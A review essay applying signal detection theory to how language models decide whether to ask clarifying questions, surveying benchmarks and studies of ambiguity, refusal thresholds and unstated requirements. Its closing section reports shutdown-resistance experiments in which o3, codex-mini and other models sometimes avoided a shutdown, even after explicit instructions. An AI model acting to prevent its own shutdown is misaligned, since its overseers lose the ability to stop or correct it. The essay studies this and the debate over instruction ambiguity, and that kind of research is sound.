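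The agents also ran without confirmation prompts, which a harness can show to get the user's approval before it runs a command. A user who sees that the agent is about to delete the wrong branch can stop it, even if the agent never asked which branch to delete. This protection has limits. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of such prompts. Unlike a clarification question, an approval request shows the user one proposed command, and someone who doesn't know that three branches fit the description may approve it without noticing the problem.

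All three models were small or mid-sized. A more capable model might search the project for clues about which branch the user meant, and so guess correctly more often. It may or may not also ask more often when it can't find enough clues. These five systems handled an unclear target so differently that their results are a weak guide to other models.

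## Separating failure to notice a gap from reluctance to ask

Daniel tells a model to write to his landlord about the kitchen tap, and it drafts a repair request without asking him anything. It may have failed to detect that he never gave his reason for writing, or it may have detected some sign of the gap and gone ahead anyway. One reply can't show which, but signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception under uncertainty, separates the two explanations by comparing replies to many requests.

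### Sensitivity and criterion

Here the signal is a gap that the model needs to ask about, and the response is asking a question. A question is a hit if the request has such a gap and a false alarm if it doesn't. If the request has such a gap and the model does anything other than ask, that is a miss.

The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of a needed gap. The amounts form one bell curve for requests with a gap and another, lower on the scale, for requests without one. The model asks whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above or below the point midway between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which use the hit rate H and the false-alarm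 rate FA and assume that both curves are equally wide:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.84) is about 1 because 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre. The value of c is positive when the model is reluctant to ask and negative when it asks readily.

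Here are two invented models:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when it needs to (H) | 60% | 80% |
| Asks when it doesn't need to (FA) | 20% | 40% |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(FA) | −0.842 | −0.253 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| c | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Balanced accuracy averages how often a model asks when it should and how often it refrains when it should. Models C and D both score 70% and are equally good at telling requests that need a question from those that don't, but Model C asks too rarely and Model D too often. Which one works better depends on how many requests lack information the model needs. If one in ten does, Model C responds correctly to 78% of requests and Model D to 62%. If nine in ten do, the two figures swap.

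A third model that asked in 60% of cases where a question was needed and 50% of cases where it wasn't would have the same hit rate as Model C, but a d′ of only 0.25. Telling it to ask more or less often would do little good.

Dong and colleagues found a real pair like Models C and D on When2Call, which tests how well a model decides whether to call a software tool. Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

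The formulas also help interpret Su and Cardie's finding that models label many questions ambiguous but ask about few of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels give a d′ of 0.63 and a c of +0.20. Its clarification questions give a d′ of about 0.71 and a c of about +2.3, after a standard correction for very low rates. Asking therefore separated ambiguous questions from clear ones about as well as labeling did, although the second d′ is rough because the model asked only about 14 questions in total. The difference is almost entirely in the criterion, c. But reluctance to ask isn't the whole problem, because with a d′ of 0.63, even a neutral threshold gives a balanced accuracy of only 62%.

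### Slope and crossing point

With several specification levels, an experimenter can fit a logistic curve to the share of runs in which the model asks:

P(ask) = Logistic(a × (x − x₀))

This has the same form as the bartender's rule for asking, with the size of the gap, x, in place of regret. The crossing point x₀ is where the model asks half the time, and it reflects the criterion. The slope a reflects sensitivity, because a model that separates neighbouring levels well goes from rarely asking to usually asking within a short distance. These are three invented curves:

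| Curve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, x₀ = 3 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| a = 2, x₀ = 4 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| a = 0.5, x₀ = 3 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |

The second row's curve is the first row's curve shifted by one level, as if the model needed a larger gap before asking. The third row's curve crosses 50% at Level 3, like the first, but the model's rate of asking depends so weakly on the size of the gap that it asks about 27% of complete requests.

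A low slope doesn't prove low sensitivity if the curve pools many tasks, because pooling can hide abrupt changes in behavior on individual tasks. The fit also treats every step between levels as equally large, although Daniel's request loses much less information when "under 80 words" becomes "short" than when the purpose is removed.

The slope may also depend on the stakes. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) derives S-shaped curves from the effort of telling similar cases apart. In this theory, a decision maker concentrates that effort around the point where the better choice changes, and larger payoffs make the curve steeper there. The theory is about decision makers in general, and nobody has established that it holds for language models. If it does, raising the stakes could change a model's sensitivity as well as its criterion.

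### Judging whether an action is warranted

Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a test that has a graded scale with a fixed zero but doesn't measure whether models ask questions. Each item describes a physical situation and a tool, and the model answers Yes or No to whether using the tool is a wise choice.

A state of 0 is normal, and the tool moves the state up or down by one to three steps. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings things:

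evidence score = |state before| − |state after|

Using the tool is wise if the score is above 0. These examples concern a person's body temperature:

| Situation | Tool | State before | State after | Evidence score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold | Blanket | −1 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold | Ice bath | −1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Very hot | Ice bath | +2 | 0 | +2 | Yes |
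| Very hot | Blanket | +2 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Slightly hot | Ice bath | +1 | −1 | 0 | No |

The first four questions need the same knowledge about blankets and ice baths, so a model can't get them all right just by knowing what the tools do. Language models estimated each tool's direction and strength, and a fixed rule then computed the scores and answers for 1,880 questions.

The researchers tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, the slope was 0.34 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.58 for the one with 32 billion. For the 21 models whose crossing point they could estimate well with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the median share of Yes answers was:

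| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. The share of Yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was roughly flat on either side. No model answered Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The jump came one step too early because the models accepted tools that slightly overshoot about as often as tools that help.

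A perfect judge would also produce a step, since every positive score calls for a Yes. Oddly, the models rejected about half of the helpful actions, however helpful they were. If weak evidence caused these errors, they should have become rarer as the evidence grew stronger. Eighteen of the 21 models leaned towards No overall.

If asking worked the same way, its response curve would jump at the first gap and then stay flat, much as people's ratings did in Tsvilodub and colleagues' second experiment. FLIPACT's main questions can't test this because they have no gaps.

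### The checks that involve missing information

Dong and colleagues compared the results with four existing tests of when to act. QuestBench tests only for missing information. It pairs 939 complete reasoning problems with versions that lack one needed fact, and the model labels each problem by whether it gives enough information for a single correct answer. When2Call tests for missing information in only some of its cases. In 1,062 of the 2,357 cases where the model shouldn't call a tool, the right reply is to ask the user for a missing detail. In the other 1,295, no available tool can help.

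Across 18 models, sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated with sensitivity on QuestBench (0.69) and When2Call (0.67). General ability explains part of this. After the researchers adjusted for scores on a broad knowledge test, which they had for 15 of the models, the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. The criterion on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with the criterion on either test (−0.02 and −0.01), so a model's reluctance to approve of an ice bath doesn't predict whether it will treat a problem as incomplete.

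One QuestBench result shows how a model's criterion for answering Yes can hide its sensitivity to missing information. Among 288 matched pairs of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B favoured "Yes, I have enough information" more strongly for the complete version in 92% of pairs. Yet in 187 pairs it answered No to both versions. Those answers alone could suggest that the model couldn't tell a complete problem from an incomplete one.

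To move the criterion, the researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with answering Yes, and trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with extra activity in that direction. All four became more willing to say they had enough information on QuestBench, with c shifting by 0.55 to 1.97. A measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on the threshold changed by less than 0.02. After this training, Qwen3-8B answered both versions correctly in 117 of the 187 pairs and answered Yes to both in 59.

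A model that becomes readier to act can also make more silent assumptions. In one When2Call case, a user asks for a temperature reading without giving a time span, and the right reply is to ask for the time span. When the researchers added the same kind of push directly, without training, Qwen3-8B chose a tool call with a time span the user had never mentioned.

### Clearer instructions and the willingness to refuse

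System prompts can also be vague or clear. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether clearer system prompts make a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones or only change its threshold for refusing. They gave 13 models the same requests with 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight types, such as prompts to answer, refuse or clarify, at three levels of clarity.

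A vague prompt of the clarifying type reads "Be careful with unclear requests." An explicit one tells the model to ask when an ambiguity affects whether it should answer, refuse or redirect. At the clearest level, the prompt also tells the model to answer clearly safe requests and refuse clearly harmful ones.

The first two columns of numbers below are the averages Gupta and Tanwisuth report. The last two are the refusal rates those averages imply.

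| Clarity of the system prompt | d′ | c | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a default action | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

Clearer prompts made models more willing to refuse but didn't reliably help them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Setting aside variation due to the other factors, clarity accounted for 19% of the variation in willingness to refuse (c) and 1% of the variation in ability to tell the requests apart (d′). The type of prompt accounted for 29% and 8%, respectively. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that emphasised refusing than with prompts that emphasised answering.

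The clearest level also adds a default action, so the last step in the table changes the content of the instructions as well as their clarity. The step from vague to explicit has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the explicit prompts include conditions that the vague ones lack.

The study provides little evidence about the newest models. It tested ten open models on all 850 safety requests, but tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 each. Of the 28 requests given to every model, only eight were unsafe. The main pattern held for the ten open models on their own.

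Prompts of the clarifying type raised the share of responses that ask for information from 32% to 47%. The researchers didn't check whether those questions were needed, so the increase could reflect a change in criterion, sensitivity or both. The response labels are also uncertain. They came mainly from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was given only the response, and a human rater agreed with 72 of 105 final labels.

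### Information that doesn't reach the response

*AmbiSteer*, by Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), studies whether models ask for clarification. The researchers showed photographs to three vision models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and asked questions like "What is the man holding?" when several men were in view. Without instructions, the models almost never asked which man the user meant.

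A simple classifier could nonetheless detect much of the ambiguity from the internal activity of one of them, Qwen3-VL. It correctly classified 77.2% of the questions in ClearVQA, a clarification test set in which half the questions were ambiguous. Low sensitivity in a model's responses therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples and may use signs of ambiguity that don't affect how the model responds.

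Instructing Qwen3-VL to ask when a question was unclear raised its clarification rate on ambiguous questions to 44%. Also steering its internal activity towards asking raised the rate to 92%, but the combination made models ask about clear questions too. Riedler and colleagues then used the classifier to decide when to steer models towards asking and when away from it. The share of questions that models handled appropriately, averaged over this test and another in which they had to list several answers, rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. The instruction and steering had mostly made models readier to ask, while adding the separate classifier improved their judgment of when to do so.

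Information in a model can also fail to reach its response for reasons other than reluctance. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether people or AI had written various German texts. Classifiers using the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. A threshold can't explain this, because moving it doesn't change the ranking. A model might likewise represent that a purpose is missing and still ask in the wrong places.

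### Whether models ask where they would go wrong

In a reference game, one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out from several. The researcher knows which object the speaker means, so they can tell when a guess would have been wrong and a question could have helped.

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, showed models three coloured grids and a description that a person had written of one of them. The models first had to choose a grid, then played again with an instruction to ask if they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of rounds when the grids looked very different and in 17% when they were more alike. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in about a quarter of rounds however similar the grids were.

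Signal detection theory applies if the signal is a round that the model got wrong when it had to choose. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of rounds and had got 29% of those wrong, so it both asked and had been wrong in 3.8% of all rounds. It had got 9% of all rounds wrong, so its hit rate was 3.8 / 9, or 42%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of rounds it had got right in which it still asked, was 10%.

| Model | Rounds in which it asked | Correct in all rounds when it had to choose | Correct in the rounds it later asked about | d′ | c |
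|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 91% | 71% | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24% | 71% | 63% | 0.3 | +0.7 |

The two models were about equally reluctant to ask, but GPT-5-mini's questions were much better targeted. Qwen would look more careful if judged by clarification rate alone. Qwen's figures cover the full set of rounds, but on the roughly 480 that GPT-5-mini also played, Qwen's questions were unrelated to its errors.

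Answers didn't help Qwen much either. When a researcher replied to all 116 questions it had asked, its accuracy on those rounds fell from 77.6% to 74.1%. Only 42% of the questions were relevant to the task, and many were as general as asking which grid the speaker meant.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closer to a graded test. In its task, a person tells an AI which of 24 puzzle pieces to place. The researchers rewrote the instructions at four levels, from over-specified to vague. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the right one, and measured how widely each model spread its probabilities.

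As instructions became vaguer, all three models made more errors and spread their probabilities more widely. They also became more likely to decline to place a piece, by about 9 percentage points per level for GPT-4.1 and 24 for the newer models. In a separate test, the researchers kept the instruction the same and added pieces that looked like the right one. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, about as steeply as it had with vaguer instructions, but the spread of probabilities barely changed. The models often moved their confidence to a look-alike instead of dividing it between the candidates.

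Whether a model notices a gap depends on where the gap is. The wording of "the pink piece" is vague, whereas "the pink spiral" is unclear only to someone who sees that there are two pink spirals. Telling a model to ask when it is unsure can't help much with the second kind of gap if the model doesn't notice it.

In the original conversations, GPT-5 asked far more often than the other two models. It asked on 22.3% of the turns where the AI in the recorded game had placed the wrong piece and on 11.1% of those where that AI had placed the right one. That gives a d′ of about 0.46 and a c of about +1.0, so GPT-5 was reluctant to ask and poor at choosing when. Another model made most of the recorded errors, so these figures probably understate how well GPT-5 chose when to ask. When the researchers described the pieces in text instead of showing pictures, GPT-5 asked more, but not reliably more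 often on the turns where the wrong piece had been placed.

Badly aimed signs of doubt can do harm. Poelitz and colleagues showed 167 people recorded moves without the puzzle board, and varied the AI's message:

| The AI's message | People accept a right move | People accept a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
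| With the description, and doubt expressed where the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The third message requires information about which moves are wrong, which isn't available when a system is in actual use. The fourth uses the model's own uncertainty, and it left people worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than the description alone did.

### Where the two numbers can mislead

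Hits and false alarms record only whether a model asked, but a model that doesn't ask can hedge, state an assumption or stop instead of just answering. If all of these count as "didn't ask", d′ doesn't distinguish a model that offers Daniel two drafts from one that guesses silently. The criterion, c, also depends on which options a test offers. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on When2Call. When JEV judged only whether to call the tool, it strongly favored calling it (c = −1.15). Once it could call, ask or decline, it chose to ask in most cases that needed a question, and c rose to +0.02.

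The formula for d′ assumes equally wide bell curves, but the widths often differ. Researchers check this by plotting z(H) against z(FA) at several thresholds. If the widths are equal, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. In Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), three small models answering factual questions had slopes between 0.52 and 0.84.

Suppose a model's line has a slope of 0.6 and it asks in 79% of needed cases and 50% of the others. If an instruction to ask less moves it along the same line, it might ask in 33% and 2%. Its d′ doubles from 0.80 to 1.62, although it has become no better at recognising gaps. A measure that allows for the slope s, which *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes, is

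d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

and it gives 0.97 in both cases. Using it requires several thresholds for each model, since one hit rate and one false-alarm rate can't reveal the slope. The problem also occurs in practice. When Dong and colleagues shifted Qwen3-8B's criterion on QuestBench, its d′ rose by 0.72, while the measure that doesn't depend on the threshold hardly moved.

The criterion can also shift with the wording of the question. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the FLIPACT questions again in reversed forms, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. Four of the models still mostly answered "No", so their apparent caution was a preference for the word. The other twelve stayed cautious after the researchers allowed for this preference. A test that includes the question "Do you need more information?" should therefore also include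 "Do you have enough?"

The best uncertainty threshold for asking a question varies. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that asked whenever their estimated uncertainty passed 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The lowest threshold did best on average, but none of the three was best for every model on both tests.

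## What response curves show about inferring intentions

If a model drafts the repair request Daniel wanted without first asking him a question, the response curve records only that it didn't ask. Neither the curve nor the correct email shows how the model came to choose a repair.

At least four explanations fit a low clarification rate, and each predicts a different result in some further measurement:

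| Why the model doesn't ask | Further measurement | Result that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| It infers the intention from context | Change a cue in the context but not the request | The reading it chooses changes with the cue |
| It falls back on a common default | Score answers against both the common reading and the one this user intended | Its answers match the common reading, whoever is asking |
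| It misses the gap | Have it list the possible readings | The intended reading is not on the list |
| It notices the gap and doesn't mention it | Look for the gap in its reasoning or internal activity | The gap shows up there but not in the response |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same response. Inference and defaults are ways of choosing a reading, while missing a gap and keeping quiet about it concern whether the model noticed that it had a choice. For example, a model can notice three readings, pick the default and not mention the others. Sensitivity and criterion help distinguish a gap the model missed from one it noticed but didn't mention, but neither shows how the model chose its reading.

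### Three readings and a cue

Suppose 70% of people who send Daniel's request want a repair, 20% want permission to replace the tap, and 10% want to thank the landlord for fixing it. A model that always writes a repair request is right 70% of the time without using any cues, but wrong for everyone else.

A model can also vary its answers without inferring what users mean. If users intend three readings of a request 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a model that picked readings at random in those proportions would be right 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time.

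Now add a cue: earlier in the same chat, the user asked which taps fit a standard sink. Suppose 60% of the people who want to replace the tap have asked this, and 5% of the others. Multiplying each reading's share by the probability of the cue gives:

- repair: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- replacement: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120
- thanks: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

These add up to 0.16, so the cue appears in 16% of chats. When it does, the probability of a replacement is 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%, and a repair drops to 22%. Three invented models would then score as follows:

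| How the model chooses | Right without the cue | Right with the cue | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a repair | 79.2% | 21.9% | 70.0% |
| At random, in proportion | 58.5% | 30.6% | 54.0% |
| The likeliest reading, given the cue | 79.2% | 75.0% | 78.5% |

Using the cue adds only 8.5 points overall, because most chats don't contain it. A test on ordinary requests could easily miss a difference that small. Sending the same request with and without the cue shows directly whether the draft changes.

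The test needs two controls. The first adds an unrelated question about cleaning a kettle. If the draft changes after that too, the model is reacting to extra text rather than to what the text implies. The second adds a cue for thanking the landlord, such as a mention that the plumber came yesterday, to check whether the model switches to replacement whenever a repair seems less likely.

A weak cue shouldn't change the draft. If people who want a replacement are only twice as likely as the others to have asked the earlier question, a repair is still the best guess, at 58%. The best guess changes only when the cue is more than 3.5 times as likely from someone who wants a replacement as from someone who wants a repair. A model that sticks to its default after a weak cue may therefore have used the cue correctly, but only its probabilities would show this.

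*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) scored probabilities this way. People spent five minutes giving information about their preferences, for example by answering GPT-4's questions about what they like to read. Each person then judged new cases, such as whether they wanted to read a particular article, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that this person would say yes. If it gave 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. The correct answer was that person's own decision, so a prediction that suits most people could score badly for someone with unusual tastes.

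### Scoring the default and the intended reading separately

Most tests accept only one answer per question. If that answer reflects the common reading, a model that always uses the default appears to understand the user. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters with 173 questions about company accounts, each with two correct answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. The researchers labelled one answer to each question as the default (what a non-expert would assume) and the other as intended.

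Given a passage that contained both the default figure and the intended one, GPT-4o answered 37.0% of the questions with the default and 12.1% with the intended figure. A test that accepted only the default would have tripled its score.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded a question if a model guessed the intended reading in at least two of ten attempts without further context, which removed the cases where guessing works. Some of the defaults are also debatable. For Meta, the default is the segment's income, though many readers would presumably think the question is about the whole company. Five people who saw only the questions and passages chose the default 66% of the time. They reported noticing a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases, so people miss the ambiguity too.

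On 200 AmbigQA questions, GPT-4o matched a specified reading 39.0% of the time and any accepted reading 84.0% of the time. The second rate is about twice the first, roughly as expected if a model picks one of two or three readings and the experimenter picks the target independently.

These scores show that GPT-4o tended towards the default, but they can't show that it is bad at inference. Nothing in the question about Meta points to the intended reading, so a model could find it only by asking or by luck. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 93.1% when the intended reading was stated outright, which shows that it can follow an explicit statement. A test of inference would need a condition between these two, where the context hints at the intended reading without stating it.

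A high clarification rate isn't evidence of understanding. When GPT-4o could ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, it did so for 99.4% of the test questions, yet its accuracy fell from 12.1% to 4.6%. In 87% of its errors, it still didn't commit to an answer after the user had replied, for instance because it asked for the exact period.

### Finding out whether the model noticed

A model can't mention a gap it hasn't detected. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity, because the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, while nothing in the wording indicates a missing detail. This doesn't hold for every gap, since the agents in AM-Bench asked more often about a missing goal than about an ambiguous one.

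The simplest check, asking the model whether a request is ambiguous, doesn't show whether it found the gap that matters, even when it correctly says yes. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie compared the reasons that models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. The models too often said that several people or things shared a name, and too rarely said that the scope was unclear. For example, a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could be asking about a continent or a single battle.

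A list of readings is more informative. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts the model to list up to five interpretations, each as a precise question with its own answer. If "permission to replace the tap" never appears on such a list, that reading probably played no part in the model's answer to Daniel. If it does appear, it may be there only because the prompt asked for interpretations.

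The intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer provide evidence from the original run. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested these models on mathematics problems with a missing premise. In about 20% of the cases where a model failed to ask for the premise, it had written in its reasoning that it needed to ask. One model wrote that requesting more details was the best approach, then gave a numerical answer. The other 80% may include cases where the gap affected the model but did not appear in its written reasoning.

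Checking thousands of these texts requires an automatic method. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to mark sentences that state that information is missing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. The method is designed to ignore general doubts and assumptions that don't mention missing information. So "I'll assume he wants a repair" would not count, although it suggests that the model saw an alternative.

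In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones using the internal activity of three small open models. The classifiers were 91% to 97% accurate, and a few neurons, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. However, the clear questions supplied context such as a time or place, so the classifiers may partly have detected the extra words.

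To test whether this activity affects behaviour, Zhang and colleagues altered it while the models processed ambiguous questions that they had previously answered directly. The models then asked for clarification or refused more often. But the researchers derived the alteration by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that the models had declined or asked about, so it may make the models more likely to decline any question. Applying it to clear questions would help to settle this, because if the models declined those just as often, the alteration would have changed their willingness to answer rather than their recognition of ambiguity.

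### AmbiBench, an early comparison with people

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) presented AmbiBench, a test of inference that a model can't pass by relying on a fixed default. Each task is to label sentences X or Y according to one feature, but every sentence has two features that could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The researchers chose the relevant feature at random, so a model that always favoured animals would do no better than chance over the whole set.

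In one experiment, people and models saw two sentences whose labels fitted either of two features equally well, then labelled a new sentence. The instruction either named the relevant feature or replaced it with the words "category withheld". Each model received 720 prompts of each kind, while a new person answered every prompt so that nobody could learn from earlier ones.

With the feature withheld, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as they should be when nothing distinguishes the two features. The one exception was that people scored 100% when the relevant feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. People's perfect score came from a shared default that happened to match the task, but it would have looked like excellent inference without the other tasks for comparison.

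When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, large models trained with human feedback, came close. Equally large models without that training and smaller models with it did poorly.

The instructions in the other experiment gave no such help, but the number of labelled sentences increased from 0 to 20. Each new sentence could reveal which feature mattered, much as a user's corrections gradually reveal a preference. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people. Every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples rule out one feature and makes no mistakes after that.

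The cue test checks whether the choice of label changes with the evidence, and here it did. Tamkin and colleagues also found that training ordinary models on a small set of ambiguous examples greatly improved their performance on new ambiguous tasks, while training on unambiguous examples did not. However, the tasks were deliberately simple, and nobody had an intention that the models could get wrong. The models also had no way to ask questions, and all predate ChatGPT. AmbiBench is now mainly useful for its design, in which two readings are equally likely until the evidence favours one.

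### Requirements that nobody stated

A developer who builds a travel assistant writes one prompt and uses it for thousands of conversations. The prompt may specify a friendly tone but not say that the assistant should mention visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such unstated requirements.

The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from real prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and an analysis of smaller models' mistakes, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. The ten varied between prompts, so the researchers could compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

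Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 points on average, and by up to 93.1. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The success rate varied with the kind of requirement:

| Unstated requirements | Share that models met at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Found in developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
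| Conditional | 22.9% |

Opening with a summary is a typical format requirement. A conditional requirement applies only in some situations, such as including a warning when bad weather is likely.

Yang and colleagues describe these successes as guesses at what the developer wanted. For format requirements, a simpler explanation is that models follow a default, and the researchers suspect that model developers build such widely shared preferences in during training. A model that opens every response with a summary meets a requirement for summaries without inferring anything about a particular developer, and it would also open with one for a developer who dislikes them. Conditional requirements, on which models did worst, come closer to testing inference because the model has to recognise from the conversation that a warning is needed.

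An experimenter could separate the two explanations by pairing each requirement with its opposite. One prompt might describe an app for busy commuters, which suggests short answers, and another might describe an app for retired people planning a long trip, which suggests detailed ones. A model following a default would give similar answers in both apps.

Stating every requirement isn't a complete solution, because models can miss more of them when a prompt contains many. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met an average of 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated only one. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Leaving out requirements that a model already meets by default can therefore improve its results on the rest, provided the default stays the same.

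### Defaults that change between versions

How well a model meets unstated requirements often changes when the model is updated. Yang and colleagues tested successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 on the same prompts. When a prompt left a requirement out, an update lowered the rate at which the model met it by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated the requirement. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that is easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

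Changing the prompt had a similar effect. How well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. The paper's summary combines these two results into the statement that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or prompt changes.

The May version's skimmable text probably didn't come from inferring what users wanted. Developers' wishes presumably changed little in three months, so a model that was tracking them should have kept producing such text. Because the skimmable text disappeared, the earlier habit seems to have matched their preference by coincidence.

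However, training on people's ratings can teach a model what most of them prefer, so a default learned that way contains information about users. An update may also correct a default that was wrong. If most people had come to find skimmable text choppy, the August version's default might have matched their preferences better than the May version's, even though its score on this requirement fell. Some updates also lowered scores on requirements stated in the prompt, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks information about what users want.

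A default can thus reflect knowledge of users in general without any knowledge of the current user. To tell whether an update improved or damaged that general knowledge, the developer would need a survey of what users want, taken at about the time of the update. The cue test still applies to knowledge of an individual user. Each version should change its answer when the evidence about that user changes, and two versions with different defaults could both pass.

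The same distinction applies to the research agents that drew more of their search terms from their own knowledge as questions got vaguer. Even when those terms suited the user, they may have reflected only what most users want.

### The dispute over shutdown instructions

In 2025, people disagreed about whether models in shutdown tests had disobeyed an instruction or received an unclear one. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. Models were partway through a set of maths problems when they learned that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 avoided the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

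Those runs contained no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sometimes did not. Critics pointed out that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shut down couldn't finish the problems. So the researchers tried four clearer wordings, all of which told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The most emphatic added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording made models avoid shutdown less often but didn't eliminate the behavior, and OpenAI's codex-mini avoided shutdown in 47% of runs with one of these instructions.

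In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied the clarity of the instruction in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition:

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
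| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

When the instructions spelled out what took priority, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their respective runs. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the earlier results better than a drive for self-preservation, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for it.

The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only runs in which the model prevented the shutdown. So Gemini's 7% doesn't mean it prevented shutdown in the other 93%.

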